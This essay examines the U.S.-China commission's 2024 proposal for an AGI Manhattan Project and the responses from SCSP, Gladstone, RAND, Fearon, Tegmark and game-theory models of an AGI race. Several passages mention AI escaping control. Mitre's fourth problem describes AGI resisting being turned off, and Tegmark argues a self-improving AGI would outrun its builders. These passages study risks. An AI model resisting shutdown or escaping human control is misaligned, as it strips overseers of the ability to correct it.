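Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to monitor how economic relations with China affect national security. The leaders of both parties in each chamber choose its twelve members, who hold hearings, receive classified briefings and publish an annual report, but cannot fund programmes or give orders to agencies. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations. The commissioners picked out ten as the most important and put the AGI programme first. All twelve voted for the report, so the proposal had support from both parties' appointees, but a single vote on all 32 recommendations does not show how strongly each member supported this one.

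The commissioners wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating". Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the Pentagon can rate its orders DO or DX. Suppliers must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before either. With a DX rating, a government project could have taken Nvidia's next batch of processors ahead of Microsoft or Meta. But the rating binds only companies under American jurisdiction, and according to the commission, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design, so the government could get chips before other buyers without increasing the number made.

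The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second describes superintelligence, so the definition doesn't make clear which one a contractor would have to build. Aschenbrenner treats them as separate stages and thinks the transition from AGI to superintelligence is the most dangerous period.

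The recommendation also has no budget, deadline or site, and it does not mention keeping the resulting system under control. That day, Anna Tong of Reuters noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy.

### The evidence for a Chinese race

The recommendation opens a long chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which is the obvious place to look for proof that China is racing to AGI. The commission's staff describe Chinese AI in detail and find the United States ahead on most measures. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders had told The New York Times that Chinese generative models were at least a year behind American ones, and the chairman of Alibaba had put the gap at two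 years. In 2022, 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States and 12% in China, though China's share had been under 3% three years earlier.

The chapter also notes that in 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI, more than half of them for autonomous vehicles and for intelligence and surveillance. This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and use it in war, but it doesn't show that China is trying to build AGI.

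Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made that objection on the day of publication. He found only a handful of references to AGI in almost 800 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the defence software company Palantir, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely looked up the 2017 plan and found a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry in 2030, about $190 billion in 2024 money. He cited a market forecast that already had China reaching $155 billion, so the target implied ordinary industrial growth. Like the safety critics of that summer, he was reminded of the imaginary missile gap of the late 1950s, when the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles.

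Lovely also listed technical errors. The commission's staff refer to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and they describe OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These slips don't affect the argument about China, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft. (Lovely's own count is off too: he gives the whole report 344 endnotes, and this chapter alone has more than 600.)

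Some readers answered that a 2017 plan is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted after ChatGPT's release, and that AGI would matter enormously whether or not the commission got its product names right. Lovely replied that if a commission with classified briefings and a full-time staff could not produce evidence of a Chinese AGI race, that was some evidence against one. This evidence is weak because the commission puts its secret findings in a classified annex.

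Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who said he had "put this idea on the table", had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. He did not claim to know that China was racing. Randall Schriver, the vice chair by then, worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. On the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

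DeepSeek had partly proved Kuiken right a few weeks before the interview. Its R1 model came much closer to the best American systems than a two-year lag would suggest, so the commission's own chapter had probably overstated the gap. But DeepSeek's success didn't support Helberg's claim about the Chinese state's intentions, because it was evidence of what Chinese engineers could do. Kuiken's argument also leaves open how much Congress should do. The possibility of a surprise is a reason to act, but it would justify better intelligence on Chinese laboratories at least as easily as a crash programme.

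*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project to the incoming president, offered better evidence. It named two Chinese bodies that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But state funding for two research institutes does not necessarily mean that China has begun a Manhattan Project.

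### Several moonshots at once

SCSP went further than the commission on how to organize the work. It wanted the government to fund several national AGI programmes in parallel, arguing that AGI is "not a pure hardware game" and that the government could therefore afford more than one attempt. If researchers are unsure which technical approach will work, several smaller programmes are more likely to include the right one. The memo's best-developed example is a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in command and the president's AI adviser overseeing the work. SCSP took that arrangement from Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme for COVID-19 vaccines, and expected that using a base would speed up permits and give government users easy access.

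The White House would also set up a six-month steering committee, like the committee of scientists that Franklin Roosevelt formed in 1940, which drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb. A national infrastructure bank would lend to companies building data centres and power supplies. SCSP left open how far the state should take over, and near the end of the memo it listed "The Nationalization Issue" as something for the government to clarify.

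SCSP relied on Altman and Bajraktari in its memo and expected "the next level of AGI" in 2025. "Level" comes from a scale by Google DeepMind researchers, on which the chatbots of 2023 already count as the lowest grade of AGI. Although the memo's date is earlier, its forecast is therefore much more modest than Aschenbrenner's forecast of a machine that can replace an AI researcher in 2027.

SCSP also asked the National Security Council for plans to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems in case a rival used such systems against the United States. Chinese planners could consider the same options against an American cluster on a military base. The memo lists many defences against theft and includes a line on sabotage, but it does not address whether building the cluster would make an attack more likely.

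### How to secure a project, and how it could fail

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year studying the practical questions raised by a national AGI project. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, laboratory researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They cite the commission's recommendation as a sign of growing demand for such a project and ask what would go wrong with it.

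The Harrises first raise the problem of hardware. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, and an intelligence service could use many of these for spying or sabotage. Moving production to the United States would take years, yet many people in Silicon Valley believed that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. If both estimates are right, a government that waits for a crisis before starting its project must either accept parts it cannot trust or lose years replacing them. The Harrises therefore want the government to begin some of the security work immediately, even if it never launches a project.

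Staffing poses a similar dilemma. A large share of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and Beijing is known to use family and financial ties to recruit sources. But excluding these researchers would remove much of the talent a project needs, as Kannegieter had warned the previous summer.

The Harrises write that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." National security professionals described to them how the race might end under present conditions: an American laboratory comes visibly close to superintelligence, Chinese spies copy what they need, and Chinese saboteurs then quietly slow the laboratory down while China's own companies use the copied work to finish first.

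They are less confident than the commission that winning would be enough. They acknowledge that people may never be able to control a superintelligence, and say this should weigh heavily in deciding what to build. They also want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or small group can use the system unchecked. But they call for speed as well, and never quite settle whether speed or control should take priority when the two conflict.

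Outsiders cannot check much of this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the Harrises blacked out passages in the public version. The Harrises are nearly certain that China has penetrated the laboratories, based mainly on anonymous testimony, along with public cases of hacking and theft. The claim is plausible, but readers cannot verify that the evidence justifies that degree of certainty.

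### The case for Apollo

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accepted that the United States needs to lead in AGI but thought the commission had chosen the wrong model, and proposed the Apollo programme instead. Chessen was a fellow at RAND and a former diplomat, and Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, or some $100 billion today, so the disagreement is not about how much to spend. Apollo was public and civilian, and its guidance and propulsion technology had many later uses, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret, army-run project with one product.

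Their main reason is that they see AGI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. A country gains from such a technology when its hospitals, schools, factories and armed forces learn to use it, and a secret laboratory does little to help them do so. Chessen and Martell borrow this point from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power depends more on spreading technologies than on inventing them. Their programme would pay for AI education, advice for small businesses, safety research, shared data and new power plants. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China finds a better approach.

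They argue that secrecy would erode public trust. Nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, they write, but the public associated it with weapons and radiation, and it spread slowly. They also doubt that America would win a race between crash programmes. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as America, so a race that depended on construction and power supply would favour China.

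Apollo is a less peaceful precedent than Chessen and Martell suggest. John F. Kennedy proposed the Moon landing to beat the Soviet Union, six weeks after it put the first man into orbit. Calling the programme a scientific endeavour did not stop either side from competing. Chessen and Martell also write that attempts to lock up AGI knowledge will probably fail. Yet they expect a single model to cost as much as $100 billion to train by 2027, and they want the government to protect such models from theft. These positions are consistent only if general methods can circulate while the finished weights stay secret. The cost estimate also counts against SCSP, since few governments could afford several attempts.

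The commission's recommendation is closer to Apollo than the name "Manhattan Project" implies. It asks for contracts with industry, which Kuiken told Axios both projects had used, and doesn't mention secrecy or military command. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, published later by Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, calls the Manhattan, Apollo and CERN comparisons "fairly lossy abstractions" because people who agree on the name may still disagree about who would own the models, who could see them and who would decide to stop.

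### Why rivals might sabotage the project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They thought a project like the one the commission proposed would fail because China would act to stop it.

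China would have a motive to stop the project however well the Americans managed it. If they built a superintelligence and controlled it, they could dictate terms to everyone else, and if they lost control of it, China would suffer along with the rest of the world. Both outcomes would be intolerable to Beijing. China would also be able to interfere, because a data centre large enough for the job is visible from space and needs enormous amounts of power and cooling. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying and covert interference in training runs, moves up to cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, and ends with missiles.

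*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that the great powers are already entering a standoff, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so no state should try. It recommends that the United States prepare to sabotage rival AI projects, keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and make more chips at home.

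The argument depends on China being able to tell how close the United States is to AGI. Satellite images can reveal new data centres but not better algorithms. An early attack on American soil would risk nuclear war over a project that might fail, and a late one would come after the weights had been copied elsewhere. China might well steal the model instead, as it does in *AI 2027*. The threat also applies to private companies, which are building data centres just as large as a government project's, though a declared national race to AGI would remove any doubt about what the data centres were for. Strategists at RAND and elsewhere have since examined whether a lead in AI could be as decisive as this argument assumes.

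Schmidt's part in *Superintelligence Strategy* is odd because he chairs SCSP, which had sent the president a memo only two months earlier asking for several Manhattan-style programmes. His name is not on the memo, and both documents call for the United States to be able to disable a rival's AGI. But *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that China will want the same ability, which the memo hardly considers.

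### "A suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejected the goal of building AGI. Soon after the commission published its report, he called an AGI race "a suicide race". He argued that AGI as the commission defined it, a system that beats people at every cognitive task, would also beat them at AI research and so could improve itself faster than anyone could follow. In his view, nobody knows how to control such a system or give it reliable goals, and neither side in a race would have time to find out, so the first country to build AGI would be the first to lose control of it. He wanted governments to develop powerful AI for specific purposes, under binding safety standards, and not to build AGI.

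Whether the United States or China builds AGI first may matter a great deal if Tegmark is wrong about control, but if he is right, Kuiken's preference for American AGI is irrelevant because neither government would be in charge. Aschenbrenner proposed using part of an American lead to work on the control problem. The commission took no position on the problem and proposed a race without discussing control in the recommendation or setting aside money for it.

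Unlike the Apollo and deterrence proposals, Tegmark's depends on China's cooperation, or at least its restraint. He thinks self-interest would give Beijing enough reason, because the Communist Party would not want to build something that could overthrow it. The commission's own staff recorded that China took part in the British AI safety summit in November 2023 and in talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024, but had shown little willingness to limit military AI. Nine days after the commission released its report, China Daily (2024) listed the AI initiative among the report's escalations, under a line saying that the report made Washington look weak and defensive.

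### The project that did not come

Congress did not fund the programme. In February 2025 the commissioners were still taking their report around Capitol Hill, where, according to Axios, most members were busy with the budget. In the defence authorization act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, a much smaller step than a crash programme. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay's predictions as of May 21, 2026, records that Congress had not appropriated trillions, the laboratories had not merged, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. The DX rating depends on that act, so the government had not granted it either.

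A year after the AGI proposal, the commission's attention had moved to quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) opened its account of the new annual report with the commission's request for a national effort on the technology. The commissioners mentioned AI alongside quantum computing, and in one passage they put AI in brackets after the word "quantum".

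On November 24, 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. It does not aim to acquire AGI or bring the leading laboratories under government control.

Private investment may partly explain this. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, more than Chessen and Martell's estimate of what the Manhattan Project would cost annually today. Companies do not always spend what they announce, but lawmakers had less reason to pay for construction that investors were already promising to finance.

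Some sceptics count the absence of an AGI Manhattan Project as evidence against Situational Awareness. They argue that if superintelligence is a few years away and will decide who rules the world, the US and Chinese governments, with their large intelligence services, should have noticed and started crash programmes. Neither is known to have done so, which suggests to them that the people with the best information do not believe the essay's premises.

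The argument has some force, but less than it seems to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a visible national project somewhere by the middle of 2026 was 40% if Aschenbrenner's premises are right and 5% if they are wrong. The chance of seeing no project is then 60% in the first case and 95% in the second. Someone who initially gave the premises a 50% chance of being right should now lower that to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%.

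The chance of 40% could also be too high. In *The Project*, a section of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the government to appear inactive until it suddenly changes course, as it did with the Second World War and COVID-19, and he expects the project by 2028. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, one reason for the delay is that officials often do not know what the laboratories have built, and some companies discourage their researchers from talking to them. But if governments can miss something this large, their failure to act no longer counts as evidence against the essay, and sceptics may fairly ask what would. By Aschenbrenner's own dates, it would count against the essay if no such project existed by the end of 2028.

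### How much came from the essay

The commission's proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's mostly in its label, its rival and its wish to get there first. The details are different.

| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The commission, November 2024 | SCSP, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for AGI | About 2027 | None | A "next level" in 2025 |
| Who builds it | Leading laboratories, merged at a secure site | AI, cloud and data-centre companies under contract | Several parallel programmes, one on a military base |
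| Public money | Trillions of dollars | No sum | No sum, but new funding vehicles and an infrastructure bank |
| Theft of models | The main American weakness | Absent from the recommendation | Cybersecurity standards and rules for protecting weights |
| Loss of control | A reason to build a lead and spend part of it | Absent from the recommendation | Little beyond international norms |

The recommendation does not give a near date, call for a secret project or address the theft of model weights. If Kuiken or his colleagues drew on the essay, they left out these parts, which are its most distinctive.

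None of the more than 200 endnotes to the chapter's discussion of chips, computing power, models, data and military AI mentions Aschenbrenner or his essay. The phrase "situational awareness" does appear in that discussion, but in a passage about Chinese commanders, who hope that AI will help them follow events on a battlefield. Kuiken told Axios that he had raised the idea with the other commissioners but did not say where he had found it.

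The commission's interest in AI predated the essay. The chapter draws on a February 1, 2024, hearing, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which Helberg helped lead four months before Aschenbrenner published. But the report covers events up to October 11, so the commissioners had four months to read an essay that many people in their field were discussing, and at least one of them probably did.

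By the standard set out earlier, the recommendation and SCSP's memo are parallel arguments. Gladstone's report is a citation, and the only one of the three proposals with a documented link to the essay. The essay's influence on the report was limited, because the Harrises had been investigating security at the laboratories since 2022 and had published whistleblowers' complaints about stolen model weights in March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner made the same complaint famous. They credit him with making a national project a mainstream idea. That may have helped Kuiken persuade eleven other commissioners, but none of them has said so publicly.

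## 2025 and 2026: RAND and academic strategists test the claim of a decisive advantage

A crash programme for AGI makes sense mainly if the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage. RAND began to study whether this is true in December 2023, when it launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. That was six months before Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, so neither that text nor AI 2027 can have prompted the initiative.

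### Planning for AGI without a date

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd call AI that matches or exceeds human ability "a technically credible possibility" and leave the timing open. Mitre directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and Predd works with him on AGI. They argue that if RAND prepares for AGI and it never arrives, some research is wasted, which is a much smaller mistake than assuming AGI is impossible and leaving the government with no ideas ready when it arrives. Even a modest probability of AGI therefore justifies preparing, so their argument doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027.

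Chorev and Predd (2025) make a similar case in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They think national security leaders could have to confront AI "this decade, if not during this presidential term", and they want plans that hold up whether one is bullish or bearish about the technology.

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd set out five problems that AGI could create for national security. Mitre presented them to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on March 25, in testimony with the same title as the paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025):

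1. A "wonder weapon" might suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind.
2. AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the countries that adopt it best.
3. It might coach people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. It might act on its own, beyond human control, and resist attempts to turn it off.
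5. The race towards AGI might itself cause a war, even if nobody ever builds it.

Mitre opened by asking what the US government would do if, in the next few years, a leading laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. He did not predict this, but he thought it plausible enough to plan for, because such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

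In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre said the government should learn what the technology can do, let military operators experiment with it, and prepare plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. These steps are modest compared with a national AGI project. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, an American wonder weapon might deter China, but the effort to build it could alarm Beijing enough to make it attack first.

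The million programmers in the testimony resemble Aschenbrenner's hundreds of millions of automated researchers, but the testimony makes a parallel argument rather than responding to his. Its notes cite Mitre and Predd's own paper, an article in The Atlantic about the limits of the AI boom, a book on military innovation and earlier Senate testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They cite neither Situational Awareness nor AI 2027, and AI 2027 was published nine days after the testimony.

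### Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent. In his account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would cross borders undetected to sabotage warheads, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If he is right, the country that falls behind can't rely on its existing weapons for protection, and losing the race threatens its survival.

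James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of five papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He cites Situational Awareness critically in his first note, listing it with *Superintelligence Strategy* and a CNAS report as examples of the habit of comparing AI with the nuclear revolution.

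Fearon uses "the nuclear revolution" to mean that a country can now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. He compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. An AGI that made one country's economy ten times larger would not change this.

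Fearon argues that a country could escape that situation only with a first strike that destroys all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of machines and people would all have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. AGI could run simulations, but they would rest on guesses about the enemy, and no one could tell whether the estimated odds of success were right.

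Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per weapon to raise that chance to 95%.

The defender can also make the task harder at fairly low cost. Decoys multiply the number of targets. Missile submarines can move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's submarine hunters. Engineers can physically separate ("air-gap") weapons control systems from outside networks, and operators can check orders against printed tables of random codes. Even a superintelligence could not predict an attack route that a commander picks by tossing a coin, because it would lack the detailed physical information needed to predict the toss.

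Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random in flight, and a country that can't get its missiles through could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities along drug-trafficking routes, or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

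Fearon concludes that fear that China will reach AGI first does not justify an all-out race or a preventive attack. Of Mitre and Predd's five problems, he worries most about terrorists using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, and he gives some weight to the instability of the race. He also expects AGI to help people spread propaganda that destroys trust within societies. He has no considered view on AI that escapes human control. He answers Aschenbrenner's military argument but barely addresses the race ending of AI 2027, in which an AI kills nearly everyone. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, which may not be true of an AI with its own aims.

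### What a defender of the essay can answer

The most serious reply to Fearon is that the defender may not have time to adapt if AGI arrives as suddenly as Aschenbrenner expects. Some of Fearon's countermeasures, such as new kinds of submarine or torpedo, would take years to build. Aschenbrenner expects a decade of algorithmic progress within a year, followed by equally rapid progress in weapons. Fearon himself says of conventional forces that it would help the defender to have "time to build and adjust".

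But the attacker has to build things too. Fearon points out that turning a brilliant design into a working weapon takes factories, training and thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Aschenbrenner's answer is robot factories, but someone would have to build those first. The two men disagree mostly about how quickly a superintelligence could turn ideas into hardware, and knowing how fast it can write software or prove theorems does not settle that. The defender can also take several measures within days or weeks, such as keeping more bombers in the air or putting out decoys.

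A defender of the essay can also object to treating each weapon's survival as independent. If a single cyberattack disabled the whole command system, all 300 weapons in the example would fail together. Fearon replies that such an attack would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Printed random codes are a good protection against this kind of attack. If operators use each code once and keep the tables secret, no amount of computing power can work out the next one, though computing power could still help an attacker bribe or blackmail the operators.

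Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that can brainwash generals or whole governments. He compares that kind of argument to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if AGI can do anything physics allows, it makes little sense to race for it, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This reply is weaker than the rest of his paper, because someone who expects one of two governments to gain that power anyway can distrust both and still prefer one.

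The essay's defenders have their strongest case when the target has no nuclear weapons, as is true of most countries. Fearon grants that AGI could help a state seize territory from a country without a deterrent, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that uses better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific. China could gain a great deal from AGI this way without threatening to invade the United States.

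Fearon has the better argument about deterrence. A leader would have to be almost certain that a first strike would work before ordering it, and Aschenbrenner gives no reason to expect such certainty about something nobody can test. If Fearon is right, the American government still has reasons to want a lead in AI, but fear of losing its deterrent within months is not a good one. Deterrence may still become more dangerous. A world in which nuclear powers hide bombs in each other's cities would be worse than today's, and Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could bring new risks.

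### Attacking because of a false belief

Even if Fearon is right, Chinese leaders might not believe him. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same volume that in that case they might attack American data centres to prevent an advantage that would never have materialized. Mueller thinks governments' expectations of AGI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's newsletter on AGI, likewise notes that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

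But fear leads to war only if deterrence also fails, and Mueller thinks deterrence usually holds. China might also prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to use faster. If it did want to attack, it could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers.

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. The United States can protect its laboratories and data centres so that one would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by reassuring China about how it would use AGI. Protection is expensive, however, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Threats do little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance is difficult while the United States is racing hard to win.

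The three can also conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted rivals to be able to disable each other's AI projects, and Mueller agrees that such vulnerability could reassure China. But the United States cannot both make its data centres as safe as possible and leave them open to attack.

Mueller also advises the leader in an AGI race not to oversell the technology's military potential to an insecure rival. He names neither Aschenbrenner nor AI 2027, but his advice applies to an essay that publicly claims superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. He doubts the government could do much about such talk, because companies and individuals seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Officials still need to hear true warnings, even alarming ones, but Mueller's advice gives them a reason to check the claim of a decisive advantage carefully before repeating it in public.

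### Is a faster race safer?

The contributors to the volume disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

| Author | Expected date | View of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | A long period of uncertainty is the main danger, so faster and more open progress could be safer |
| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Speed makes companies and governments cut corners |
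| James Fearon | None given | Being first brings too little military advantage to justify panic |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | The leading states and companies should agree on common standards |

Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the danger lies in the years before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. She compares those years to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quick and visible advance would shorten the dangerous years before AGI. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid wars caused by misunderstanding.

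Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the race is dangerous because of its speed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He notes that outside experts now get only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. He fears that armies will do the same and hand more decisions to machines, until two automated systems escalate a clash faster than any human can stop it. He compares this "flash war" to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs sent prices plunging within minutes.

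Kreps's argument depends on rivals seeing each other's progress, but a race gives them a motive to hide it. She recognizes that a country that discloses its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. She therefore assumes a moderate level of openness, which is much of what she would need to show. Speed also helps only if it leads quickly to AGI. If it leads to half-finished systems that armies deploy before they understand them, it adds to the confusion she wants to end. Brundage's worry requires fewer assumptions, and he offers evidence that companies already cut corners.

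His forecast is close to Aschenbrenner's, but he cites neither text and had his own view of the industry from inside OpenAI, so his is another parallel argument. He also predicted that AI would be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early for coding at least, since OpenAI's agents still failed at many half-day research tasks in October 2026.

Brundage proposes common safety standards, with inspectors checking compliance partly by tracking the large stocks of chips that advanced AI requires. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a traditional treaty can work, because the same AI runs supply chains and drone swarms. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell military from civilian uses would learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI distinct hardware or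 other markers. They say this can work only if being first to AGI does not let one state eliminate its rivals, so their plan depends on Fearon being right, or at least on governments believing he is.

The volume's reference list includes Situational Awareness but not AI 2027, although it had been out for five months. Kreps and Mueller, like Brundage, name neither text in their papers.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

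RAND also studied the race using the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two of its mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised in 1950. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when the race between two countries takes this form.

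Each country chooses either a steady pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as a loss of control or a war.

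A country that accelerates alone raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Being first is worth A − B more than being second. Accelerating against a steady rival therefore pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Abraham and her co-authors give no figures, so this example assumes that A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 5. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than 5. In the table of expected payoffs, the first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

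| | China steady | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States steady | 70, 70 | 53, 77 |
| United States accelerates | 77, 53 | 65, 65 |

The United States gets more by accelerating than by staying steady, whether China stays steady (77 versus 70) or accelerates (65 versus 53). The same is true for China, so both accelerate and get 65, although both would get 70 if they both stayed steady.

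If the loss from disaster rises to 20, accelerating against a steady rival brings only 62, so neither country wants to be the first to break an agreement to go slowly. But a country that thinks its rival is accelerating should still accelerate, because that brings 50 instead of 38. In this model, accelerating adds no further loss once the rival has done it. Fear of disaster is therefore not enough to stop the race, however great the disaster. Each country also needs a way to check what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

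Fearon's argument can be read as a claim about A − B. If a nuclear deterrent protects the second country from the winner, raising its payoff from 40 to 80, the gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4. That is less than the cost, which is still 5, so mutual restraint becomes stable. The race could therefore slow if both governments came to believe Fearon, even if no one became more afraid of AI.

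A second version of the game runs over many rounds, with a chance p in each that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, each country earns C per round if both stay steady, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country has to commit itself to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the first example, the second bracket equals 12 − 5 = 7. Suppose that a steady pace earns 2 more per year than accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the left side is about 0.8 and restraint holds. If the chance is 40%, the left side is about 4.7 and restraint fails. Short timelines alone can therefore turn a stable peace into a race. This assumes that a steady pace earns more in the meantime, which is doubtful while investors reward the companies that release new models fastest.

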